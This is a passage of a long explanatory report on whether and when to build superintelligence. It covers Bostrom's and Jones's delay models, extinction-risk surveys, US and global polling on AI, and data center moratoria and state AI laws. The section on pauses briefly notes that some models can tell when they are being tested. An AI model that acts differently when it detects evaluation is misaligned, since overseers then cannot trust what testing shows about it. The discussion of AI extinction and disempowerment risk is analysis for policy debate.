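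Bostrom then asks whether it would be better to wait while researchers make AI safer. Suppose that launching today would carry a 50% risk of killing everyone, and that safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. The first year of waiting lowers the risk by five percentage points. In Bostrom's model 2.5% of people die during that year, so waiting is worth it. Each further year removes less risk, and the best time to launch is after 9.4 years, when the risk is still about 19%. If the initial risk were 20%, the best delay would be only eight months.

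These delays are probably too short. Bostrom gets the 2.5% by spreading deaths evenly over the 40 years an average person has left. But 170,000 deaths a day add up to less than 1% of the world's population a year, because most people are far from old age. So about a third as many people would die in the first years of waiting as he assumes.

The results also change if people care less about later years. Suppose the risk is 50% and research makes no progress. Bostrom's advice is to launch immediately if people value all years equally, but never to launch if they value each year 3% less than the one before, unless AI also makes life much better.

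### People who don't exist yet

Bostrom had given nearly the opposite advice in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), because he counted everyone who might ever live. With advanced technology, people could settle other stars, and the nearby galaxies could support enormous populations. Even his most cautious estimate was that each second of delay loses more than ten trillion potential lives, which seems to be a reason to hurry.

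Bostrom argued that the size of the possible future is a reason to be careful rather than to hurry. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a decade's delay would lose only a tiny fraction of what is possible, while extinction would lose all of it. Since one percent of a billion years is ten million years, lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

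The two papers are consistent because they start from different views about whose interests count. Bostrom had already noted in 2003 that someone concerned only with existing people would have to balance safety against speed. In the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he wrote that he does not endorse this narrower view all things considered, and that he was working out what follows from one part of a more complicated ethics.

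Critics in that discussion replied that existing people care about what happens after their deaths, so a calculation that ignores the future misrepresents even their own wishes. Others doubted that this concern is strong, pointing to falling birth rates and the weak response to climate change. Both sides have evidence, because governments plan centuries ahead for nuclear waste but spend far more on people alive now. Hardly anyone would delay a cure for cancer by ten million years to make humanity one percentage point safer. But a person who gives future generations even modest weight has a reason to wait longer than Bostrom's 2026 paper recommends.

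Jones found that caring more about the future can also favor taking the risk. If AI permanently halved the death rate, later generations would live longer too, and with low enough discounting the acceptable risk rises above 90%. Jones's model assumes that people who turn AI down can never adopt it later. Bostrom assumed in 2003 that they could adopt it once it was safer, in which case future people would lose almost nothing by the delay. So for anyone who counts future people, the acceptable risk depends heavily on whether refusing AI now means refusing it permanently.

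### Whether waiting makes AI safer

Waiting helps only if the risk falls in the meantime, and Bostrom had no measurements on which to base his assumed rates of safety progress. He expects the fastest progress in the first weeks or months after a system capable of superintelligence exists, because researchers could then test the system itself and use it to help with safety research. He therefore suggests being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly toward that point and pausing briefly before full deployment.

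This plan requires a company to stop when its product is most valuable and its rivals may be only months behind. Jones describes the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company reasons that slowing down alone would achieve little. The plan also requires people to recognize when to stop, which may be hard because some models can already tell when they are being tested.

Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. Research might move to less careful countries or to the military. Chips and methods might keep improving during the pause, so that AI would advance suddenly when it ended. A temporary ban could become permanent, or governments might build an oppressive system to enforce it. He doesn't estimate how likely these outcomes are, and some apply more to a ban by one country than to a company that uses its lead to do extra testing.

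The models are easy to get wrong. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (Houlden, 2024) extended Jones's work to include pauses. More than a year later, Houlden reported a coding error in the results on pauses. With the corrected code, a pause was the best choice in some cases.

### Who may take the gamble

A heart patient chooses whether to have surgery, but most people would have no say in whether a company launched superintelligence. In the discussion of Bostrom's paper, Jan Kulveit, who has written about people gradually losing power to AI, objected that the surgery comparison leaves out the patient's preferences and has a planner decide. People may want their children to be safe, or to live in a world they understand, and a count of life-years doesn't include these wishes. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the case for speeding up AI "abhorrent" in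 present circumstances.

One objection to building superintelligence is that nobody may risk other people's lives without their agreement, however good the odds. Similarly, a surgeon may not operate on a competent adult who refuses, even if the operation would very probably succeed.

Defenders of taking the risk can answer that holding AI back is also imposed on people. Someone dying of cancer might gladly take the risk, but would have no say if others banned the technology. Societies also routinely expose people to danger without asking each of them. Planes fly over houses whose owners never agreed to it, and there would be no air travel if everyone had a veto.

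But those dangers are small, governments that allow them answer to voters, and the victims or their families can sue. An extinction would leave nobody to vote or sue. Requiring everyone's consent would rule out far too much, including perhaps any decision about AI. But letting a handful of companies make the choice is much harder to defend, and Jones's and Bostrom's calculations don't give them the authority to make it. A vote in one country would not fully solve the problem either, because people everywhere else would face the same risk.

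People's interests also differ a good deal. In the worked example with 7 − 1/*c*, someone who consumes a fifth of the average would break even at a risk of 69%, while someone who consumes five times the average would do so at less than 3%. Bostrom similarly concludes that people who are old, ill or poor have more reason to want superintelligence soon. But the 69% figure assumes that AI would make the poor person ten times richer. If AI's owners kept the gains, a poor person would face the same risk of death without any benefit, unless AI also brought better health.

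### Estimates of the probability

These break-even figures are of little use without an estimate of the actual risk. For the most widely cited survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers in October 2023. One question asked for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median of 1,321 answers was 5%, but the mean was 16.2%, because a minority gave very high figures.

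Those answers are now dated, since they came before AI agents were very useful. Newer figures are often higher, but they come from different kinds of people answering different questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that a Harvard audience, asked a slightly altered version of the same question, gave a median answer between 40% and 60% before the event. People who attend a talk on extinction are probably more worried about it than most.

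Some AI researchers have given similar numbers. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who put the risk of extinction at about 50% without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Carlsmith's figure of more than 10% covered the period up to 2070.

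*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a broader survey, used a much lower threshold. A "catastrophic" outcome could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, either of which humanity would survive. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks. They gave 18 of them a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if nothing changed, and still gave five that chance if governments and companies took practical precautions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* sets a different threshold, the death of more than 10% of the world's population. Newspapers and campaigners tend to quote such figures side by side, which makes them look more comparable than they are.

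All of these numbers have a weak basis. As Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out, there are no past cases to count, and if forecasters underestimate the risk and humanity dies out, they can't learn from the mistake. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that a group of forecasters had mostly been accurate about tests of AI's research skills. Three quarters of them also gave more than a 10% chance of extremely bad outcomes such as extinction, but their accuracy on near-term test scores is little evidence that they are right about that.

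People with good records disagree as well. In a 2022 tournament described in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1%.

Even the form of the question can change the answer enormously. In a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people gave a percentage, and about 750,000 times smaller when they gave odds in the form "1 in X". Many respondents evidently had no settled figure in mind.

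Asking AI models does not solve the problem. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports 241 models' answers to the question that Grace and colleagues had asked. The models were trained on human writing, so their agreement on roughly 10% may only repeat human guesses.

This uncertainty matters more for whether to accept the gamble than for whether to spend more on safety. With the 7 − 1/*c* formula, Jones's limit is 4.9% if AI brings only faster growth and 29% if it also halves the death rate. Someone who puts the risk at 1% should accept the gamble in both cases, someone who puts it at 10% should accept only in the second, and someone who puts it at 50% should refuse in both. But all three have good reason to want more spent on safety, as long as the money does some good. Jones told Gilson that a person need not believe the probability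 is 90% before wanting to act, because even 1% would justify large and costly measures.

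## What the public thinks and which reasons move it

Pollsters can ask people how they value wealth, long life and safety, whereas Jones and Bostrom had to make assumptions. But polls seldom ask people to weigh curing diseases against risking extinction. Most Americans say they worry about AI or want it to develop more slowly, and few are enthusiastic, but polls provide much less information about why they hold these views.

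### American opinion since 2021

The spread of AI through everyday life made 52% of American adults more concerned than excited in June 2026, compared with 37% in November 2021. Another 9% felt more excited than concerned, and 37% felt both equally. The 2026 figures come from a survey of 3,488 people reported in Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

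Nearly all of the increase happened within about eight months, as the concerned share rose from 38% in December 2022, just after ChatGPT came out, to 52% by early August 2023. It has stayed between 50% and 52% since then, according to Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026). The margin of error is nearly two points, so the latest rise, from 50% to 52%, may be due to chance.

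Although the total was steady, concern rose from 39% to 55% among adults under 30 between 2024 and 2026, and fell from 56% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64. The share of under-30s who were more excited than concerned has fallen from a quarter in 2021 to 11% now.

Other pollsters found a clearer turn against AI in the past year. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a telephone survey of 1,397 adults in March 2026, in which 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up from 44% in April 2025. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026, which returned it to about its 2023 level of 40%.

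Support also depends heavily on how the question is worded. Gallup lets people answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and about half do, but Quinnipiac doesn't offer that option. For its *AI Adoption Report* (2026), NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, asked 1,090 adults about American society over the next 20 years.

| Poll | Subject of the question | Unfavorable | Favorable | Other answers |
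|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | More AI in daily life | 52% more concerned | 9% more excited | 37% equally concerned and excited |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, March 2026 | The person's own daily life | 55% more harm | 34% more good | 11% no opinion |
| Gallup, 2026 | AI's overall effect | 39% more harm | 9% more good | 52% equal harm and good |
| NORC, November 2025 | Society over 20 years | 54% worse | 37% better | 9% no difference |

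An AI company could honestly say that more than a third of Americans expect good things from AI, while an opponent could honestly say 9%.

Many more people agree that AI is developing too quickly. AP-NORC, a polling center run by the Associated Press and NORC, surveyed 2,140 adults on September 24–28, 2026 (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Of these, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States, a quarter thought the pace was about right, and 8% thought it was too slow. Democrats were more likely to say "too quickly" (76%) than Republicans (54%), but most people in both parties said so.

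Jacob Coxon's public warning on leaving Anthropic that same month probably did not create the wish for a slower pace. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that nearly two thirds of Americans had already said AI was advancing too quickly in a February survey of 5,119 adults, conducted for Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026).

### AI's makers and other countries

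People who build AI expect much more of it than the public does. Anthropic's *The AI expectations gap* (October 2026) compared the company's staff with US adults. Of the employees who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do and differed mainly about its future.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of data on AI, describes a similar gap between experts and the public in older surveys. In 2024, 73% of American AI experts thought AI would have a positive effect on how people do their jobs, compared with 23% of the public. For medical care, the figures were 84% and 44%. Both groups were pessimistic about AI's effect on elections and personal relationships. In another survey, experts expected generative AI to assist with 80% of American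 work hours by 2030, while the public guessed 10%.

The public seems to expect less of AI than its makers do, yet likes it less. Most people's worry probably doesn't come from believing that superintelligence is near. Experts' optimism may partly reflect better information, but they also chose to work on AI and often earn their living from it.

Americans are unusually wary of AI compared with people in other countries. The polling company Ipsos questioned 23,216 adults in 30 countries in spring 2025. According to Stanford HAI, 59% said products using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, but 52% said such products make them nervous. People in China and Indonesia were the most excited, and fewer than half of them were nervous. North Americans and Europeans were generally less excited and more nervous.

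One possible explanation is trust in government. Only 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in any country surveyed, compared with 81% in Singapore. People who expect officials to step in when something goes wrong have less reason to worry. But countries also differ in wealth, growth and press freedom, and online surveys in poorer countries tend to reach educated city dwellers, so these comparisons can't establish the cause.

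Many people in continental Europe are neutral or unsure about AI's effect on society. An opinion article in Social Europe describes a survey of nearly 14,000 people by the pollster Mandate. Half of Americans and 46% of Britons said AI was already having a negative effect on society, compared with 35% in the seven continental European countries surveyed. But between 41% and 45% of people in Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary were neutral or didn't know. The article suggests that Europeans are calmer because they have not yet had large job losses or fights over giant data centers. If so, European opinion could become more like American opinion once those things happen.

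### Jobs, control and lost skills

Americans agree more about AI's effect on jobs than about almost anything else to do with AI. Pew Research Center found that 71% expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024, while 5% expect more. Gallup found that 79% expect fewer jobs within ten years.

In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 70% of adults expected AI to reduce job opportunities, but only 30% of those with jobs worried that their own might become obsolete. These answers are compatible, since AI could eliminate one job in five and most workers would still keep theirs. They also fit the payroll evidence, in which the shortfall came mostly from reduced hiring. The youngest adults surveyed, born between 1997 and 2008, were the most pessimistic, with 81% expecting fewer opportunities.

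People can expect AI to eliminate jobs without opposing it for that reason. For *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025), Pew asked 5,023 adults in June 2025 to rate AI's risks to society and explain their rating in their own words. Of these adults, 57% rated the risks high or very high. Within that group, 27% wrote that AI would weaken human abilities and connections, for example by making people lazy or less able to think. Another 18% mentioned false or unreliable information, 17% mentioned people's ability to control AI, and 11% mentioned crime and other misuse. None of these four reasons concerns jobs or religion.

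The 17% who mentioned control are about one adult in ten, and not all of them were thinking of a machine takeover. One man in his sixties, for example, wrote that society would be too slow to regulate a fast-moving technology.

"Control" is just as ambiguous in the AP-NORC survey, where Labow reports that about eight in ten adults wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control. A similar share said the same about protecting American workers, but respondents didn't have to choose between the two, so the survey can't show which mattered more to them. When asked about control, some may have been thinking of superintelligence, and others of a nurse who can overrule a computer. The second kind of control certainly has wide support. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 81% wanted both a person and an AI to read medical scans even if the AI had proved more accurate than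 a person, and 80% were unwilling to take a job with an AI program as their direct supervisor.

### Messages about extinction and messages about jobs

For *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues wrote 18 short messages about AI, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans four messages at a time, 15 times each, and asked which was the most compelling and which the least. Messages about jobs did best on average, followed closely by those about children. Existential risk came last overall, though it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

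Trippenbach and two co-authors work for organizations that want stronger action on AI's risks, and the fourth author works for a campaign agency. They set out to learn how to mobilize the public. Their affiliations and aim don't make the result wrong, and people who fear extinction had no obvious motive to find that talking about it works badly. But the method only ranks messages against one another, so the lowest-ranked message might still persuade many people. The ranking also doesn't show whether even the top message would persuade people to do anything.

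The results also depend on wording, because each theme had only three messages. A single message, about a chatbot therapist that made its user doubt reality, lowered the average for mental health. Better-written warnings about extinction might have scored higher.

The study also contains evidence against basing a campaign on jobs. Participants in Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups cared deeply about work but rarely saw losing it as a political matter, and many thought it was up to them to retrain. An emotionally powerful message about job loss may therefore lead people to retrain rather than protest.

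Critics also complain that extinction warnings distract people from present harms. Three experiments by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found no such effect. Their 10,800 participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, described its immediate harms or stressed its benefits. People were already more concerned about immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation, than about catastrophe.

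This is good evidence against the claim that one fear crowds out the other in readers' minds. It is weaker evidence about politics, because legislatures have limited time and newspapers have limited front-page space, even if readers can worry about several things at once. The two studies are compatible, since a warning about extinction can raise people's fear of it without making it the reason most likely to get them to sign a petition.

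### Religion as a reason for opposition

There is much less survey evidence on religion than on jobs. Kennedy and colleagues found that 73% of Americans want AI to play no role in advising people about their faith in God, compared with 66% for matchmaking and 60% for decisions about governing the country. By contrast, 66% wanted AI to play at least a small role in developing medicines. The 73% can't all be counted as religious opposition, because an atheist could also object to AI advising people about God.

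A few surveys examine whether religious people hold different views. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) surveyed 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers in May 2024 about AI that could have experiences of its own, such as pleasure and pain. Among the public, 31% thought governments should ban such systems and 41% disagreed. Members of the public who were more religious were more likely to support regulation and bans, while the more religious AI researchers were more likely to want governments to encourage such systems.

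The contrast suggests that faith may not move everyone's views in the same direction, but this result is tentative. It comes from an exploratory analysis and concerns one unusual kind of AI. The public sample was American while the researchers worked in many countries, so the more religious researchers may have come from places where people think better of AI. The correlation also doesn't show that people opposed such systems because of their faith.

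Surveys by the Christian polling firm Barna come closer to measuring religion as a reason people give for their concerns about AI. Barna's *AI is Becoming a Spiritual Authority, Even Among Practicing Christians* (2026) reports an online survey of 1,514 adults in November 2025. Among practicing Christians, 83% worried about AI misinterpreting scripture, 73% about people losing their faith because of it, and 65% about AI beginning to act as a replacement for God. The last concern resembles the charge of idolatry in the Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova*.

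Yet religious worry about AI evidently doesn't keep people from using it. Among practicing Christians, 48% said they would trust AI with their own spiritual growth, and 34% agreed that its spiritual advice is as trustworthy as a pastor's. In a second article on the same survey, Barna reports that 44% of practicing Christians use AI often or very often in their personal lives, compared with 31% of all adults.

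Barna's figures warrant some caution. Its research partner, Gloo, is a technology company that serves churches, and the survey used quotas instead of a random sample. More than half of the practicing Christians said they would trust AI with building meaningful relationships, while only 5% of adults in Pew's survey thought AI would make people better at forming them. The gap is very large, although the two surveys asked different questions.

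Lifeway Research, which studies Protestant churches, found in September 2025 that 61% of 1,200 Protestant churchgoers were concerned about AI's influence on Christianity. The share was 67% among those with evangelical beliefs, according to Christianity Daily's *3 in 5 churchgoers concerned about AI's impact on Christianity*. The churchgoers split almost evenly on whether pastors should use AI to help prepare sermons.

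Both firms asked mainly about AI in religious life, and a Baptist who dislikes AI sermons may have no objection to AI in hospitals. Neither survey shows how many people oppose powerful AI because of their faith, and Jews, Muslims, Hindus and Sikhs barely appear in this research, so the share of American opposition that is religious is unknown.

Moral discomfort that is less explicitly religious is easier to find. Half of Americans told Pew that AI would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, and 53% said it would make them worse at thinking creatively. These worries overlap a good deal with Pope Leo XIV's, but the people who share them didn't necessarily get them from religion.

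### Using AI while disliking it

AI use has grown even though opinion has not improved. Pew Research Center (2026) reported in June that about half of American adults use chatbots and roughly a quarter use them every day. Two years earlier, 33% used chatbots, according to Tech Newsday's *Americans are using AI chatbots more than ever, but most remain skeptical* (2026), though Pew has since changed its question. In the newer survey, 16% expected AI to have a positive effect on society over the next 20 years and 40% expected a negative one.

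Daily use of AI at work also rose, from 15% of adults in April 2025 to 23% in November, according to NORC. The share who never use it at work fell from 58% to 45%.

People who use AI a lot like it better. In NORC's November survey, 66% of those who used it daily in their personal lives thought it would make society better, compared with 19% of those who never used it. But opposition may not fade as more people try AI, because people who already like a technology tend to take it up first, and later users may come to it reluctantly. Young adults use AI more than older people, yet they have recently turned against it the fastest.

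People can have several ordinary reasons to use something they disapprove of. A student may think chatbots are ruining education and still use one because everybody else in the class does. If all job applicants use AI to send a hundred applications each, employers get swamped and nobody gains an advantage, but an applicant who refuses does worse. People in these situations can sincerely want rules that restrain everyone, including themselves.

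Others have little choice about using AI, because an employer may require it or a search engine may put AI answers at the top of the page. Kennedy and colleagues found that 57% of Americans feel they have little or no control over whether AI is used in their lives, and 61% want more control over how it is used. People can also use AI without trusting it much. Quinnipiac found that 51% of adults had used AI to research a topic, up from 37% a year earlier, but only 21% trusted its information most or almost all of the time.

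### How strongly people hold these views

A poll gives an activist's answer the same weight as that of someone who had never thought about the question. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 80% of adults were concerned about AI, but that total combines 38% who were very concerned with 42% who were only somewhat concerned. Ignorance alone doesn't explain this concern, since half of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. However, people are poor judges of their own knowledge.

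AI has also ranked low among the problems people care about. Trippenbach and colleagues describe a June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland, who considered AI less important than war, climate change and unemployment. The survey predates the events of 2026, and its ranking may understate how much people worry about AI, since worries about unemployment may partly be worries about AI.

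Most of the poll questions mention no trade-offs, so the answers don't show whether people who say AI is developing too quickly would accept a year's delay, higher prices or a later cure for cancer in return for a slower pace. The polls also don't show whether people have in mind a homework helper or the superintelligence that Yudkowsky fears. Votes, refusals to use AI at work and hours spent at public meetings are better measures of how strongly people feel, because people have to give something up to do these things.

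## How opposition changes where and how AI is used

Opponents of AI can change how companies use it only if somebody has the power to refuse. In the United States, a town council can refuse a building permit, a state can forbid certain uses, and a union can hold out for a contract that limits automation. An employee can also ask, on religious grounds, to be excused from using AI. Fights over data centers have had the most visible results so far.

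### Permits and moratoria

A developer usually needs a local government's permission to build a data center. Zoning rules set what owners may build on each piece of land, so a company that buys farmland has to ask the council to rezone it or grant a special permit. The council normally holds a public hearing before it approves the project, refuses it, or demands changes such as quieter cooling equipment. Neighbors have much less influence where the zoning already allows data centers.

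A moratorium keeps this process from starting. Edmond, Oklahoma, for example, isn't accepting applications for the rezoning and building permits a data center would need. In November 2026 its council voted 5–0 to extend the pause until June 30, 2027, to give officials more time to consider new rules, according to Greenwood's *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (2026).

Such measures spread quickly in 2026. In June, Chang's *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans* (2026) reported more than 300 local bans and moratoria since 2023, the vast majority from 2026. By October, nearly 500 towns, cities and counties had adopted one, according to ABC 10 News San Diego's *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026).

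New York became the first state to impose a data center moratorium in July, when Governor Kathy Hochul paused certain state environmental permits for up to a year for projects that need more than 50 megawatts, roughly the average demand of 40,000 homes. Data Center Watch (2026), in *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*, notes that the projects seeking to connect to the state's grid at the time needed more than 12 gigawatts in total. Maine's legislature had passed a moratorium in April, but the governor vetoed it.

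In August the governor of Texas, Greg Abbott, also paused approvals until officials finished an audit of connections to the state's grid. The audit concerns the supply of power, so the projects held up in Texas shouldn't all be counted as victories for protesters. But Abbott was running for re-election against an opponent who wanted a moratorium, so politics may have played a part.

People's support for a local data center depends heavily on whether it would raise their energy bills. *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (Draeger, 2026) describes a Politico poll from early 2026 in which 37% of respondents would support a new data center in their area and 28% would oppose it. Support fell to 23% if the data center would add $5 a month to their energy bill, and to 12% if it would add $50.

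The first $5 a month therefore reduced support more than the next $45 did. Sixty dollars a year is a small sum for many households, so some people were probably objecting to paying anything for a technology company's electricity. When asked about their biggest concern as AI improves, 29% of people chose higher electricity costs, 24% chose blackouts and 21% chose job losses. Data centers have raised electricity costs in only some regions, and the poll doesn't show how people would react to a data center that lowered their bills.

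Other polls found much more opposition. Gallup reported in March 2026 that 70% of Americans opposed having an AI data center built in their neighborhood. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) cites an October poll by Bowling Green State University in which 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on building new data centers. The polls' wording differs, and "neighborhood" suggests somewhere nearer than "area" does. Opposition may also have grown stronger during the year.

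### How many projects opposition stopped

The main counts of data center projects affected by opposition differ because the organizations count different things. Heatmap Pro, the data service of an energy news site, counts projects canceled after sustained local opposition, and its results appear in Heatmap News' *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026). Relae, a climate company formerly called Carbon Direct, counts projects that community opposition stopped. Johnson's *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (2026) reports 16 of these in the third quarter, up from seven a year earlier. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) also includes projects that opposition only delayed. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) gives Data Center Watch's figures for the second quarter.

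| Months of 2026 | Tracker | What it counts | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | At least 75 projects, about $130 billion |
| April–June | Data Center Watch, in TechSpot | Blocked or delayed | 45 projects, $68 billion |
| July–September | Relae, in Johnson | Stopped | 16 projects, $64 billion |
| July–September | Heatmap News | Canceled | About $130 billion |
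| January–September | Heatmap News | Canceled | At least $260 billion |

Even for the same three months, Heatmap's total is about twice Relae's. Heatmap considers its figure an undercount, because developers disclose their planned investment for only about 60% of projects. Gizmodo (2026) reported an earlier Heatmap count of two cancellations due to local opposition in 2023, six in 2024 and 25 in 2025. Part of that increase must come from developers proposing more data centers, but organized resistance has grown too. Fortune (2026) reported that the number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 in the first three months of 2026.

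These totals may overstate the effect of opposition. McLaren (2026), in *Data center cancellations double*, reports that local governments formally denied seven of Relae's 16 projects, zoning bans stopped four, and developers withdrew the other five. The first eleven were government decisions. Developers who withdraw may do so because of protests or because they couldn't get a power connection, a customer or a loan, and they often have no reason to say which.

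The losses are also hard to compare with the whole building boom. Heatmap News expects the largest technology companies to spend more than $800 billion on data centers and AI in 2026. Comparing that with the $260 billion in cancellations, nearly a third as much, is misleading because companies spend a project's budget over several years and would never have built some of the projects anyway. In May, Fortune (2026) put blocked projects at 8% to 20% of one year's capital spending. It also reported that the credit rating agency Moody's considered the chip shortage a more acute constraint than local opposition.

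Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* gives a much smaller estimate. The delayed projects would need 2.3 gigawatts, about 6% of the 38 gigawatts that the industry expects to bring online in 2027. This estimate covers only the effect of bans, which communities often adopt when nobody is trying to build there, so many change very little, at least at first. Data Center Watch (2026), in *Briefing 09/24/2026*, describes governments from Alaska to Florida that restricted data centers before developers had proposed any projects.

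The much larger totals from Heatmap and Data Center Watch include refusals and withdrawals of particular projects, which probably account for most of the effect so far. But Relae attributes four stopped projects to zoning bans in one quarter alone, which is hard to reconcile with a total of three projects delayed by more than 300 bans. Either the two counts define an affected project differently, or one of them is incomplete.

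### Whether the projects moved

A canceled project can reappear elsewhere, and the totals above don't show how often that happens. The developer Tract withdrew a $14 billion project in Goodyear and Buckeye, Arizona, after residents opposed it and local authorities blocked the rezoning it needed. In August 2024 Tract announced a revised project near Buckeye's airport, this time with the mayor's support.

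When a country restricts data centers, developers can move to a neighboring one. Singapore's government paused new data centers from 2019 to 2022 because they used so much electricity and land, and developers built many across the border in Johor, Malaysia, instead. The pause was not a response to protests, but a company that loses a site to protesters has the same reason to look for one nearby.

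Data centers are easier to move than hospitals or shops, because a model trained in one state can answer questions in another. Moving still takes time and money, especially when few sites have enough power. If many states adopted moratoria at once, companies would have fewer places to go. So far, opposition has more clearly changed where companies build than how much computing power they end up with.

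TechRadar's *59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community* reports that some developers are suing over local refusals and have started to win. Protesters elsewhere may have less power to stop a project. In the Indian city of Visakhapatnam, where Google plans a large data center, the state government approved more than 6.5 gigawatts of AI data centers while residents protested over land, water and electricity.

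### What the midterms changed

Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, found that voters sided with limits on data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on November 3, 2026. The measures they adopted included five complete bans, 12 partial bans and three six-month moratoria. Voters in Sunbury and Defiance, Ohio, for instance, banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments, including data centers.

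Some measures gave residents a continuing say rather than imposing a ban. Grove City, Ohio, now requires a public vote on any development that would use more than 50 acres of land, 20 megawatts of power or half a million gallons of water a day. In Perry, Ohio, developers of very large data centers must give the community financial guarantees to get certain tax breaks.

These results overstate how hostile the whole country is, because people tend to organize votes where there is already a dispute. Nine of the 40 measures were also non-binding. Even so, several Ohio bans passed with around 70% of the vote or more, and few local politicians are likely to ignore that.

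It is harder to tell how much data centers mattered in contests between candidates. In Ohio, the Democrat Sherrod Brown called his Republican opponent, Senator Jon Husted, "the face of data centers" and beat him. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, lists other winners who campaigned on data centers, but cautions that one issue rarely decides a statewide race. Voters were also worried about the cost of living and corruption. Democrats gained a net 262 state legislative seats nationwide, according to Bonatesta, and a swing that broad would have helped many of these candidates anyway.

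Some of the winners will have power over data centers, whatever the reason they won. The incoming governors of Georgia and Maine, Keisha Lance Bottoms and Hannah Pingree, have both called for a pause, so a bill like the one Maine's governor vetoed in April would have a better chance. Democrats also took control of Georgia's Public Service Commission for the first time since 1996. The commission regulates the state's main electric utility and can make data centers pay more of the cost of new power plants without blocking their construction.

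Leading the Future, a political group whose donors include Andreessen's investment firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spent millions of dollars on candidates. Ruddock thinks it got little for the money. CBS News' *Midterm elections could zap the data center buildout, experts say* (2026) reports that Wall Street analysts expect the Democrats' victories to slow construction in some places. The analysts made this forecast before the new governors and legislators took office.

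A national moratorium looks much less likely in the near future. Sanders's bill would stop construction of AI data centers that draw more than 20 megawatts until Congress passes a comprehensive AI law. By the election, neither his bill nor any other federal bill to restrict data centers had left committee. Some leading House Democrats backed a national moratorium afterward, but President Trump, who wants the United States to build quickly, could veto one.

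### State laws on AI in care and at work

A state law can forbid a specific use of AI, whereas a data center ban affects all uses slightly, if at all. In August 2025, Illinois made it illegal to offer therapy by AI. Licensed therapists may still use AI for tasks such as scheduling, but AI may not make treatment decisions or conduct therapy with patients. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

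The Illinois law mainly stops companies from selling a chatbot as a therapist. It can't stop a lonely person in Chicago from telling a general-purpose chatbot about a divorce. It also exempts religious counseling, so it doesn't address the objection that a machine should not give spiritual advice. The Illinois branch of the National Association of Social Workers supported the law. Its members have a professional concern for patients and an economic interest in keeping the work, and it is hard to tell which counted for more.

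Most state laws on AI in care and employment are milder. Since January 2025, California has required that a health insurer's decision to refuse treatment as medically unnecessary be made by a doctor or other qualified professional, not by an algorithm alone. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell workers when they use AI in decisions about hiring, discipline or firing, and has barred uses that discriminate. Employers who comply can keep using the software, but they have to spend more on notices, checks and lawyers.

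Unions have had trouble getting stronger rules even in California, where they are unusually strong and Democrats control the government. The California Labor Federation backed a "No Robo Bosses" bill that would have stopped employers from relying only on software to discipline or fire people. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025 as too broad.

In 2025, 38 states adopted about 100 AI measures, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures. That number gives some idea of how active the states were, but not of how much AI use they prevented, because it includes measures that forbid nothing, such as rules for governments' own use of AI.

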